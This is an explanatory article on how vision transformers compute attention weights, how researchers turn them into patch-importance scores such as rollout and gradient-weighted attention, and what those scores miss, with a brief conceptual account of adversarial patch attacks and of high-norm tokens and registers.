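# Attention weights in vision transformers as a signal of patch importance, and attacks that reallocate attention

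## Patches, tokens and attention weights in a vision transformer

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. At every layer it computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each patch contributes to the updated description of every other patch. Researchers often draw these weights over the image as a heat map and interpret the bright areas as the patches that matter to the model's answer. Attackers use this interpretation to choose which part of an image to alter, and some defences use it to treat an unusual concentration of attention as a sign of tampering. The evidence is mixed on whether the weights show what the output depends on.

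*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with pieces of words as its units. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible, using image patches in place of the pieces of words. Until then, convolutional neural networks (CNNs) had dominated image recognition. A CNN slides small filters across the image, so it combines neighbouring pixels first, whereas a vision transformer can combine patches from opposite corners in its first layer.

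### From pixels to tokens

Cutting a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16 pixels gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. In general, an image of height H and width W yields N = HW/P² patches of side P. Each patch in the photograph holds 3 × 16 × 16 = 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The model multiplies this list by a learned matrix, and the resulting vector is the patch's token. In the standard "Base" size the token also has 768 entries, but smaller models use 384 or 192.

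Attention by itself does not depend on the order of the patches, so shuffling them would only shuffle the results. The model therefore adds to each token a learned vector for its place in the sequence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a version without these vectors and tested its features on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, using five labelled examples per category. Accuracy fell only from 64.2% to 61.4%, so the model could do much of the task without position information.

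A class token is added to the 196 patch tokens. It starts as a learned vector tied to no patch and gathers information from the patches as the 197 tokens pass through the layers. After the last layer, a small classifier computes a score for each category from the class token alone. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, point out that this arrangement forces attention to carry information from the patches to the class token, because the training signal enters only through that token. Some vision transformers drop the class token and average the patch tokens instead, so no single token's attention stands for the prediction. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging worked about as well once they had adjusted the learning rate.

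### How the weights arise

From each token the layer computes three vectors, using three learned matrices. The query and the key serve for matching: a token takes much from those tokens whose keys resemble its query. The value is the content that a token passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and with d for the length of a query or key, the computation is

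A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV.

The entry of A in row i and column j is the attention weight that token i gives to token j. In each row, softmax raises e to the power of each entry and divides the results by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. Vaswani and colleagues explain the division by √d by noting that if the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Without this division, long vectors would produce large dot products, softmax would give nearly all the weight to one token, and training would stall because the gradients would be too small.

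For example, suppose that three patches show a dog's ear, its eye and some grass, that d = 4, and that the ear's query is (1, 1, 1, 1). Let the keys be (1, 1, 1, 1) for the ear, (1, 1, 0, 0) for the eye and (1, −1, 0, 0) for the grass. The ear's row of A is then as follows.

| Patch | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
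| Eye | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output for the ear is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.755, 0.335).

If someone repaints the grass so that its key becomes (2, 2, 2, 2), its dot product with the ear's query rises to 8, and the row changes to 0.114 for the ear, 0.042 for the eye and 0.844 for the grass. The ear and the eye lose most of their weight even though their pixels haven't changed. Attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so a patch can lose attention merely because another patch gained it.

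Each layer performs this computation several times in parallel. Each parallel copy is called a head and has its own matrices and its own A. The Base model has 12 heads per layer, each with d = 64. It joins their outputs end to end and multiplies them by another matrix to produce 768 entries. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head attends. They found that in the early layers some heads attend across most of the image, while others concentrate on patches near the query patch. In the second half of the network, most heads attend widely.

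The layer then adds the attention output to the token's previous value. Because of this residual connection, a token keeps its earlier content even if its attention weight on itself is close to zero. A feed-forward block follows and transforms each token separately. In the Base model, it expands the token's 768 entries to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the result back to 768, again with a residual connection. Tokens therefore exchange information only in the attention step, but much of the computation happens in the feed-forward blocks and does not appear in A.

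### Model families

Five families account for most of the experiments on attention and patch importance.

- ViT is the original model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, which learned from labelled images, in its strongest versions from about 300 million of them. It comes in Base, Large and Huge sizes with 12, 24 and 32 layers, and a name such as ViT-L/16 gives the size and the patch width.
- DeiT, from Touvron and colleagues, has the same architecture as ViT-Base (with two smaller siblings) but needs only ImageNet for training. Some versions carry an additional token that learns to reproduce the labels assigned by a second network.
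- DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) presented in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, learns without labels: a student network learns to match the output of a teacher, itself a running average of the student, across different crops of one image. Its successor DINOv2 adds a second task, in which, as *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes it, the student matches the teacher's features at patches hidden from the student.
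- CLIP, from Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together to match 400 million images with their captions. The image encoder is a vision transformer in some versions and a CNN in others. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) notes that many large vision-language models, which answer in text about images, build on these encoders.
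- DETR, from Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, finds objects and draws boxes around them. A CNN processes the image first, so DETR's tokens stand for cells of the CNN's output, typically one per 32 by 32 pixels, and a set of learned "object queries" takes the place of the class token.

These differences affect how an attention map can be interpreted. DINO's class token was not trained to predict a category, and a token in DETR already contains information that the CNN gathered from around its cell.

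### From attention map to importance

ViT-Base produces 12 × 12 × 197 × 197 attention weights for a single image, about 5.6 million numbers, but a map of the patches has only 196 values. The simplest way to reduce the weights to a map is to pick one head in the last layer, take the class token's row of A, drop the class token's own entry and arrange the rest in a 14 by 14 grid. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image gives the familiar heat map. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a paper on fooling robot controllers, arranges its scores in a 16 by 16 grid and enlarges it by bicubic interpolation. One variant of its attack changes only the patches with the highest scores. The smooth contours in such heat maps come from the interpolation, since the grid has only one value per patch.

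Other choices of row, head and layer give other maps. Caron and colleagues show the class token's attention in the last layer for separate heads. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) averages over heads and shows the row of one chosen patch. To rank patches, it adds up the attention each receives from all tokens in all heads of a layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues use attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) subtracts the dataset's average map from each image's map, because its model gave weight to the same tokens in many images.

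However attention is scored, researchers usually infer that a patch which receives much attention matters to the output. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested that attention might, as a side benefit, make models more interpretable. Fu and colleagues describe their summed score as a measure of a token's importance. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded from their maps that the model "attends to image regions that are semantically relevant for classification". Their evidence was a set of example pictures, some of them randomly selected. These pictures reasonably support a first impression, but inspecting maps cannot establish what the classifier would have done without those regions.

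Part of the difficulty is the word "matter", which covers three separate claims.

A patch can matter in the sense that it depicts the object. An observer can check this by laying the attention map over an outline of the object, without looking at the model's output. Caron and colleagues found this kind of evidence in a model trained without labels, where the class token's attention traces the shapes of objects. Such a map is plausible, meaning it looks right to a person.

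A patch can also matter because removing it changes the output. To test this, one can cover the patch, run the model again and compare the scores. A map that agrees with the results is faithful to the model. A faithful map may not be plausible, and vice versa. A patch in the middle of a dog's flank depicts the dog, but covering it may not change the score for "dog" if the neighbouring patches show the same fur. A patch of open water depicts no boat, yet covering it may lower the score for "boat" if the model has learned to associate water with boats.

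Finally, a patch can matter in the sense that its information reaches the output. Attention weights bear most directly on this kind of importance, because they scale what one token passes to another. *VIP* (2025), a method for hiding chosen regions of a photograph from vision-language models, relies on this by altering the image so that the encoder's attention weights let less information through from those regions to later layers. However, information that reaches the output may not affect the prediction. For example, the colour of the dog's collar may reach the class token in full without changing the score for "dog".

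*GeoThreat* (2026), a paper on attacking models that interpret satellite images, describes rolling out attention across layers as a common way to find critical patches, but argues that such scores mainly reflect a patch's relevance to the current image. The patches that best push the model towards a chosen wrong answer may be different.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In the classic form, the changes spread over the whole image, and a bound, usually written ε, limits how much any pixel may change so that a person notices nothing. To make an adversarial patch, the attacker instead overwrites a small region and may change its pixels without limit, so the result is often easy to see. The patch can coincide with one of the squares into which the model cuts the image, but it doesn't have to. In their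 basic attack, Fu and colleagues overwrite exactly one square of 16 by 16 pixels, 1/196 or about 0.5% of the image, and train its pixels partly to draw attention.

Some adversarial patches work only on the image they were computed for. Others work across many scenes, and *STRAP-ViT* (2026) names surveillance, autonomous driving and face recognition as applications where these would be dangerous.

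Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. An attacker with full ("white-box") access can inspect the model's weights and intermediate results and compute gradients, which show how the error would respond to a small change in each pixel. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) assumes white-box access, so its attacks can target the attention computation directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on a substitute model and hopes that it also fools the target. *GeoThreat* does this using an image encoder such as CLIP's as the substitute, and its targets are vision-language models whose internals are unknown.

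The standard algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers usually credit to Madry et al.'s *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, then returns any pixel outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. The attacker repeats these two steps, often from a random starting point, to produce the adversarial image.

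Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. It applies only to the attack and budget used to measure it, because a model that withstands faint changes across the whole image may still fail when an attacker overwrites a single patch.

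## How attention weights become a patch score, and what the score leaves out

An attacker who can alter only a few patches, or an engineer who wants to discard patches to save computation, needs one score per patch. Several methods compute this score from the attention matrices, and they can rank the same patches in opposite orders. Methods that use only attention weights also leave out parts of the computation that affect the prediction.

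The model has L layers with H heads each. In the formulas below, A(l,h) is the attention matrix of head h in layer l, Ā(l) is the mean of the H matrices in layer l, and c is the class token.

### Scores from a single layer

A common score for patch j is the class token's attention to it, averaged over the heads of one layer:

score(j) = Ā(l)[c, j] = (1/H) Σₕ A(l,h)[c, j].

Researchers often choose the last layer because the classifier reads the class token directly after it. The average weights all heads equally. If one head out of 12 gives a patch a weight of 0.6 and the others give it 0.01 each, the patch scores 0.059, about the same as a patch that receives 0.06 from every head. Jo, Jang and Park (2025) object in *GMAR* that averaging dilutes the informative heads. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025), which works with models that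 take both text and video, weights each head by its strongest attention to the visual tokens, so heads that hardly attend to them count for less.

The score that Fu and colleagues use in Patch-Fool, the attention a patch receives from all tokens, is the sum of a column of each head's matrix, added over the heads:

received(j) = Σₕ Σᵢ A(l,h)[i, j].

The column sum measures how widely the model distributes a patch's content within one layer. It gives attention from a patch of sky the same weight as attention from the class token, so a patch can score highly even if the class token attends little to it.

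### Combining the layers

Any single-layer score depends on which layer the researcher picks. In *SVIP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) plotted the attention on 49 patches across the 12 layers of a vision transformer and found that the important patches differed from layer to layer. They wanted to find patches unrelated to the object and concluded that they might pick the wrong ones if they used only a few layers. They therefore aggregated the attention of all layers and trained a small classifier to predict the resulting scores from the raw patches.

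The simplest way to aggregate is to average the class token's attention over the layers as well:

average(j) = (1/L) Σₗ Ā(l)[c, j].

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, argue that this blurs the signal because layers have different roles and tokens accumulate context from layer to layer. The formula treats "patch j" as the same thing in every layer, but after the first layer, the token at position j also contains information from other patches. Attention to that token in layer 10 is therefore attention to the whole mixture.

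Attention rollout is an attempt to trace the mixture back to the original patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, start from the residual connection. If a layer's output is its input plus the attention-weighted sum, and if one ignores everything else in the layer, then the new tokens equal (A + I) times the old ones, where I is the identity matrix. Halving this makes each row sum to 1 again, and multiplying over the layers gives the rollout matrix R:

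Â(l) = 0.5 Ā(l) + 0.5 I,  R = Â(L) Â(L−1) … Â(1),  rollout(j) = R[c, j].

Each entry of R adds up the strengths of all routes from an input patch to a final token, where a route's strength is the product of the weights along it. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes this as a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. The process starts at the class token after the last layer and steps back one layer at a time. At each step it stays at the same position with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves according to the attention weights. A patch's score is the probability that the process ends at that patch.

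*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses rollout because scores taken from the last layer or averaged over layers treat each layer independently and may misrepresent what accumulates in the class token.

Small differences in the calculation can change the patch ranking. Some authors multiply the matrices A + I without halving them, which doubles every score at each layer and leaves the ranking unchanged. But Chen and colleagues sum the heads instead of averaging them before accounting for the residual connection, so in a layer with 12 heads, attention counts 12 times as much as the token's own content. The order of multiplication also matters. Abnar and Zuidema multiply each later layer from the left, so the class token's row begins with the last layer's attention and works back to the input. The formula in *SVIP* multiplies from the right, so that row begins with the first layer's attention.

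Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A patch's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the class token without exceeding any capacity. A single route is as strong as its narrowest pipe, whereas in rollout it weakens with every step. Abnar and Zuidema put the running time of attention flow on the order of d²n⁴ for n tokens and d layers, against dn² for rollout. For the 197 tokens and 12 layers of ViT-Base, these expressions differ by a factor of more than 400,000. Chefer and colleagues left attention flow out of their experiments because it was too slow.

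### An example with three tokens

Suppose that a model has two layers with one head each, a class token and two patches, P1 and P2. The attention weights in layer 1 are as follows. (Softmax never gives exactly zero, so the zeros stand for very small weights.)

| Layer 1 | to class | to P1 | to P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| P2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In layer 2 the class token gives 0.1 to itself, 0.8 to P1 and 0.1 to P2. The other rows of layer 2 don't matter, because the classifier reads only the class token. The recipes give these scores:

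| Recipe | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class token's attention, layer 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Class token's attention, average of both layers | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Attention received from all tokens, layer 1 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Rollout without residual connections | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Rollout with residual connections | 0.2475 | 0.2575 |
| Attention flow with residual connections | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Averaging puts P1 far ahead because the class token attends strongly to P1 in layer 2. But without a residual connection, layer 1 has already turned the token at P1's position into a mixture of 10% P1 and 90% P2. The class token takes 0.8 of that mixture, so it receives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from P2 and only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 from P1. The remaining routes add 0.11 for P2 and 0.01 for P1, bringing the totals to 0.83 for P2 and 0.09 for P1.

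With the residual connection, the token at P1's position keeps more of P1 and is now 55% P1 and 45% P2. The class token's row becomes (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) in layer 2 and (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) in layer 1. The score of P1 is then 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.2475, and that of P2 is 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.2575.

These two scores are nearly equal, and their order depends on the assumption that each token keeps exactly half of itself. If the kept share is above about 51%, P1 scores higher than P2. At 80%, P1 scores 0.148 and P2 scores 0.065. The share depends on the lengths of the vectors the layer adds together, so the architecture doesn't fix it at one half. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) compares the half-and-half assumption with a measured ratio, computed from vector lengths in 32 language models.

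### What Abnar and Zuidema tested

The original evidence for rollout and flow comes from text. Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer, with six layers of eight heads, to read the beginning of a sentence and predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should agree with "key". The model was right 96% of the time. To estimate each word's importance, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They computed the rank correlation between these changes and each attention score over 2,000 sentences (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). They repeated the comparison with input gradients, which estimate how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's vector.

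| Score for the class token at layer 6 | Correlation with word replacement | Correlation with input gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of that layer alone | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Rollout and flow clearly beat last-layer attention in this model. First-layer attention alone did almost as well as rollout and flow. Its correlation with word replacement was 0.69, while in layers 2 to 5 the correlation for attention alone was between −0.11 and 0.20. The strong first-layer result fits the argument about mixing, because in that layer each token still stands for its own word.

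The advantage nearly vanished in a larger model, a compressed version of the language model BERT. On 100 sentences from a sentiment task, the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for the last layer's attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because their methods rest on many simplifying assumptions. Their results support tracing attention back to the input rather than using a deep layer's attention alone, but they do not show how well rollout works on images. Later tests examined that by removing patches.

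### What attention weights leave out

Even a perfect method of combining attention weights across layers would use only part of what each attention layer computes.

An attention head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, so a large weight on a short vector may contribute little. Suppose a token gives one patch a weight of 0.8 and its value vector has length 0.1, while a second patch gets a weight of 0.2 and its value vector has length 2. Their contributions have lengths 0.08 and 0.4, so the second patch contributes five times as much despite its smaller weight.

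Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how often this happens in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large weights to punctuation and to a separator token that marks the end of a passage, although changing the separator's weights hardly affected the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens had short vectors where attention was high. For the separator, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69. These tokens therefore contributed little despite their large weights, which supports the view that a head attends to the separator when there is no useful information to gather.

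For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean. The correction is therefore modest for most tokens and large for a few conspicuous ones. Kobayashi and colleagues also used attention in a German-to-English translation model to guess which German word corresponds to which English word. Choosing the word with the longest weighted vector, rather than the one with the highest weight, lowered the error rate in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%.

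The length of the value vector can also mislead, because the output projection, the matrix that combines the heads, may shrink some directions and stretch others, so a long vector can come out short. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the vector after the projection. In their notation, token x contributes α f(x), where α is the attention weight and f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O. W_V and b_V produce the value vector, and W_O is the head's part of the output projection. The length of α f(x) still shows only how much a patch changes the receiving token, and a large change can be in a direction that later layers and the classifier barely use.

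Direction also determines whether heads reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose one head gives a patch a weight of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4, and the transformed vectors are (0.5, 0) in the first head and (−0.75, 0) in the second. The contributions, (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0), sum to zero. Averaged attention gives the patch a high score of 0.5, although it has added nothing to the token. Kobayashi and colleagues address this by adding the contributions of all heads before measuring the length of the sum.

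The feed-forward block can amplify the part of a token that came from one patch and suppress the part that came from another, and the attention matrix does not show this. *LIG* (2026) notes that rollout leaves out both the feed-forward block and the size of the value vectors. Rollout also omits the normalisation layers, which rescale the tokens.

Rollout corrects for the mixing of patches only if content combines in proportion to the attention weights. In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) analysed how the rollout matrix changes as layers accumulate. They use the Dobrushin coefficient κ, half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows, to measure how much the rows differ. It is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when two rows have no overlap. They prove that every row of a rollout matrix for d tokens lies within 2κ(d−1)/d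 of the average row. When κ is small, the class token's rollout scores are therefore almost the same as any other token's, and all are close to the average row, which is the column sums divided by d.

Multiplying layers tends to lower κ. Biccari and colleagues show that the product's coefficient is at most the value obtained by multiplying (1 + κₗ)/2 across all layers, where κₗ is the coefficient of layer l's attention matrix. For a 12-layer model with κₗ = 0.5 in every layer, this upper bound is 0.75¹² ≈ 0.03. With κₗ = 0.9 it is about 0.54, so depth alone does not guarantee that the rows converge.

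Biccari and colleagues measured the effect in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. The coefficient κ fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.00076 with eleven and 0.0000015 with twenty, while accuracy barely changed. Rollout in the deeper models thus contained almost no information about which token had received the content. It still ranked the measurements, and its scores were less uniform in trained models than in untrained ones. They compared this ranking with one from an attribution method that estimates each input's effect on the prediction. Depending on depth, the two rankings shared an average of 50% to 78% of their top six measurements, but their rank correlation over all 72 was close to zero. These models had no image patches or class token, so the figures do not carry over directly to vision transformers.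 But the bound applies to any rollout matrix, and a researcher can compute κ for a vision transformer before relying on the class token's row.

Finally, attention weights don't show which class a patch is relevant to, or whether it counts for or against that class. Chefer and colleagues point out that rollout produces the same map of an image for every class, so if a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" is also the map for "cat". Since all weights are positive, a patch that lowers the score for "dog" can look as important as one that raises it. Contributions that should cancel add up instead, which Chefer and colleagues give as one reason why rollout can highlight irrelevant tokens.

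*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout is closer to the model's own computation than methods that add gradients afterwards, because the attention matrices govern how information travels from the patches to the class token. That is a good reason to use rollout to study the paths information can take, but a weaker reason to use it to rank patches by their effect on the prediction.

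### Gradient-weighted attention

Several methods keep the layer-by-layer structure of rollout but weight the attention by its effect on a chosen category. The version in Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, is the easiest to follow. One picks a category t, takes the model's score yₜ for it and computes the gradient ∇A, which shows how yₜ would respond to a small change in each attention weight. Each weight is then multiplied by its gradient, negative products become zero, and the mean over the heads gives one matrix per layer:

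G = meanₕ (∇A ⊙ A)⁺,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Starting from R = I, the method updates R to R + G R at each layer and takes the class token's row at the end. For DETR, which has no class token, it takes the row of one object query and so obtains a separate map for each detected object.

The gradient accounts for much of what the weights omit. A head's output is AV, so the gradient of yₜ with respect to the weight A[i, j] is the dot product of patch j's value vector and the gradient of yₜ with respect to the head's output at token i. Multiplying this gradient by A[i, j] therefore measures how much patch j contributes to that output in the direction that raises yₜ. The score depends on the length and direction of the value vector and, through the gradient, on the output projection and all later blocks.

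In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and value vectors of length 0.1 and 2, suppose both vectors point in the direction that raises the score for "dog" and the gradient has length 1. The products are 0.08 and 0.4, so the patch with less attention now ranks first. If the longer vector points the opposite way, its product is −0.4. The method sets negative products to zero, so the map leaves out evidence against a category. The patch with more attention then ranks first with 0.08, even though the other patch lowers the score five times as much as this one raises it.

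Because the negative products are removed before averaging, heads still cannot cancel each other out. If a patch raises the score by 0.3 through one head and lowers it by 0.3 through another, its average is 0.15 instead of 0. The gradient is also limited because it describes small changes, and removing a patch is a large one. Multiplying the layers together counts some of the later layers' effect twice, since the gradient at an early layer already reflects all later layers. The result ranks the patches for one category but does not divide the category's score among them.

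Chefer and colleagues' earlier method (2020) multiplies the gradient by a relevance score instead of the attention weight. It computes relevance by layer-wise relevance propagation, which assigns a total of 1 to the chosen category and passes it back through the network. Each step divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, keeping the total constant. Chefer and colleagues prove that the usual rule fails to preserve the total when a layer multiplies two computed matrices, as attention does with A and V, and add a normalisation to restore it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies this conservation of the total as a property that attention alone lacks. In 2021, Chefer and colleagues replaced relevance with the attention weights, which made the method easier to implement and to apply to other kinds of attention.

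Jo and colleagues use the gradient only to weight the attention heads before a rollout. Each head's weight is the sum of its absolute gradients divided by the total over all heads. The resulting map depends on the category, but the absolute values discard the sign, so a head that lowers the category's score can receive as much weight as one that raises it. The method did better than plain rollout on all four of their tests, which compare the model's confidence on full and partly hidden images. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) describes LeGrad as computing gradients with respect to the attention maps and aggregating them across the layers.

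## Where attention falls in trained vision transformers

The belief that attention marks the important patches comes in large part from DINO, whose class token's attention follows the shapes of objects even though the training data had no labels for where the objects were. Caron and colleagues found that different heads in the last layer attended to different objects or parts, including small and partly hidden ones.

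To measure how closely the maps follow objects, they kept the highest-scoring part of each map, containing 60% of the attention mass, and compared this mask with annotated object outlines in PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs. The appendix reports the same scores but gives the threshold as 80%, so it is unclear which was used. The measure, called Jaccard similarity or intersection over union, is the area shared by the mask and the object divided by the total area they cover together. If the mask covers 50 patches, the object covers 40 and they share 30, the score is 30/60, or 50%.

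| Weights of the ViT-Small model | 16-pixel patches | 8-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| Trained with labels | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| DINO | 45.9 | 44.7 |

The random network scores about 22 because even a meaningless mask partly overlaps the object. Training with labels adds only 2 to 5 points, while DINO adds about 23.

Three other methods that learn without labels, MoCo-v2 (46.3), SwAV (46.8) and BYOL (47.8), scored slightly higher than DINO with 16-pixel patches. *ViTAMINS* (2026) still calls it unclear whether such maps are exclusive to self-distillation, DINO's way of training. MoCo-v2's score suggests that they are not, since MoCo-v2 instead learns to tell views of one image apart from views of other images.

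A model whose attention outlines objects better is not necessarily a more accurate classifier. Of three models compared here, the ViT-Small trained with labels has the worst attention map but the highest ImageNet accuracy, at 79.8%. A linear classifier reaches 77.0% on DINO's features and 71.4% on BYOL's.

### Differences between training methods

Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, investigated why supervised models' attention maps are poor. They averaged the class token's attention over 5,000 ImageNet photographs, separately for each head and layer, in ViT-Base models trained with six methods. In the later layers of DINO and MoCo, the average is a blob in the centre, because these heads attend to the main object and photographers tend to put it in the middle. MAE and BEiT, which learn by reconstructing corrupted images, spread their attention more widely.

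In CLIP and the model trained with labels, attention in the middle and late layers falls on a few scattered positions instead, and the same pattern recurs across heads and layers. The pattern remains after averaging over thousands of different photographs, so it can't depend much on what any one of them shows.

Walmer and colleagues also measured the overlap between attention and object outlines layer by layer. It levelled off around layers 3 to 6 in all six models, then dropped near the middle of the network in CLIP and the label-trained model. Those two models therefore separate objects from background, but attention in the last layer doesn't show it. Their features continue to improve in the layers with scattered attention patterns. Walmer and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that scene parsing is complete by these layers and that the remaining computation contributes to the final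 decision.

All six models also contain heads in which each token attends to a neighbour at a fixed offset, for example the patch directly above it. In these heads, a patch receives attention because of its position, regardless of what it depicts.

These overlap scores come from the best head in each layer, and Caron and colleagues' example masks also show the best head of each model. Finding the best head requires knowing the object's outline. Averaging all heads on a new image may give a much less accurate outline.

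Adversarial training, in which an attack alters the training images, can give supervised models clearer attention maps. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, compared an ordinary DeiT-Small with one trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range. In the ordinary model, the six heads in the last layer have mostly sparse, similar maps. In the adversarially trained model, attention concentrates on the object and different heads attend to different parts, much as in DINO.

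They found a related effect in XCiT. Its attention mixes feature channels instead of patches, so they used the length of each patch's key vector as the map. After ordinary training, the maps have bright patches at seemingly random positions, and these disappear after adversarial training. The evidence is a few example images, without an overlap score. The clearer maps also came from a less accurate model. The adversarially trained DeiT-Small classified 66.4% of 1,000 unaltered images correctly, compared with the 79.8% that Caron and colleagues report for ordinary supervised training at that size.

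### High-norm tokens

Bright spots in the background are common in the attention maps of larger and newer models. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found them because DINOv2 performed badly with LOST, an algorithm that locates objects without labels and works well with DINO. LOST compares the vectors of all patches, starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, adds patches similar to it and draws a box around the result. DINOv2's attention maps had small, very bright spots, often in plain background. Darcet and colleagues also found similar spots in DeiT-III, a later training recipe for supervised vision transformers, and in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, but none in the original DINO or in MAE.

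The tokens at these spots have unusually long vectors. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens have a length (norm) between 0 and 100 at the output, but 2.37% exceed 150, the cut-off that Darcet and colleagues chose by eye. That would be about six tokens in an image of 256 patches. These high-norm tokens separate from the rest around layer 15 of 40. They appear only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes.

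Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours at the start of the model, before any attention. The patches that later became high-norm tokens were much more similar to their neighbours than other patches were, so their content was largely redundant. High-norm tokens also occur more often near the image border, where photographs usually show background.

Darcet and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple models that try to read a given piece of information from a single token.

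| Information to read from one DINOv2 token | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet category (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm tokens contain less information about their own patch and more about the image as a whole. The difference in whole-image information is small on ImageNet but very large for aircraft and cars. The pixels in a patch of plain road or sky do not show the type of car, so that information must have come from other patches through attention. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information.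 The probes support the claim about storage but do not establish that later layers retrieve the information, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

### Registers

If the model stores global information in patch tokens for lack of other space, adding extra tokens should keep that information out of the patches. Darcet and colleagues added registers, which are input tokens that correspond to no patch, have learned starting values and are discarded at the end. They trained DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 with and without four registers. In the models with registers, the long vectors occurred only in those tokens, and the bright spots disappeared from the attention maps. In DINOv2, one register was enough to remove the visible spots.

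The registers seem to take over the role of the high-norm tokens. In a DINOv2 model without registers, a probe on a high-norm token identified the type of aircraft in 73.3% of images. In a model with one register, a probe on the register did so in 71.1%. A probe on an ordinary patch was right about 15% of the time in both models.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy, without → with registers | LOST on PASCAL VOC 2007, without → with registers |
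|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7% → 84.7% | 11.7% → 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2% → 78.1% | 38.8% → 37.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.3% → 84.8% | 35.3% → 55.4% |

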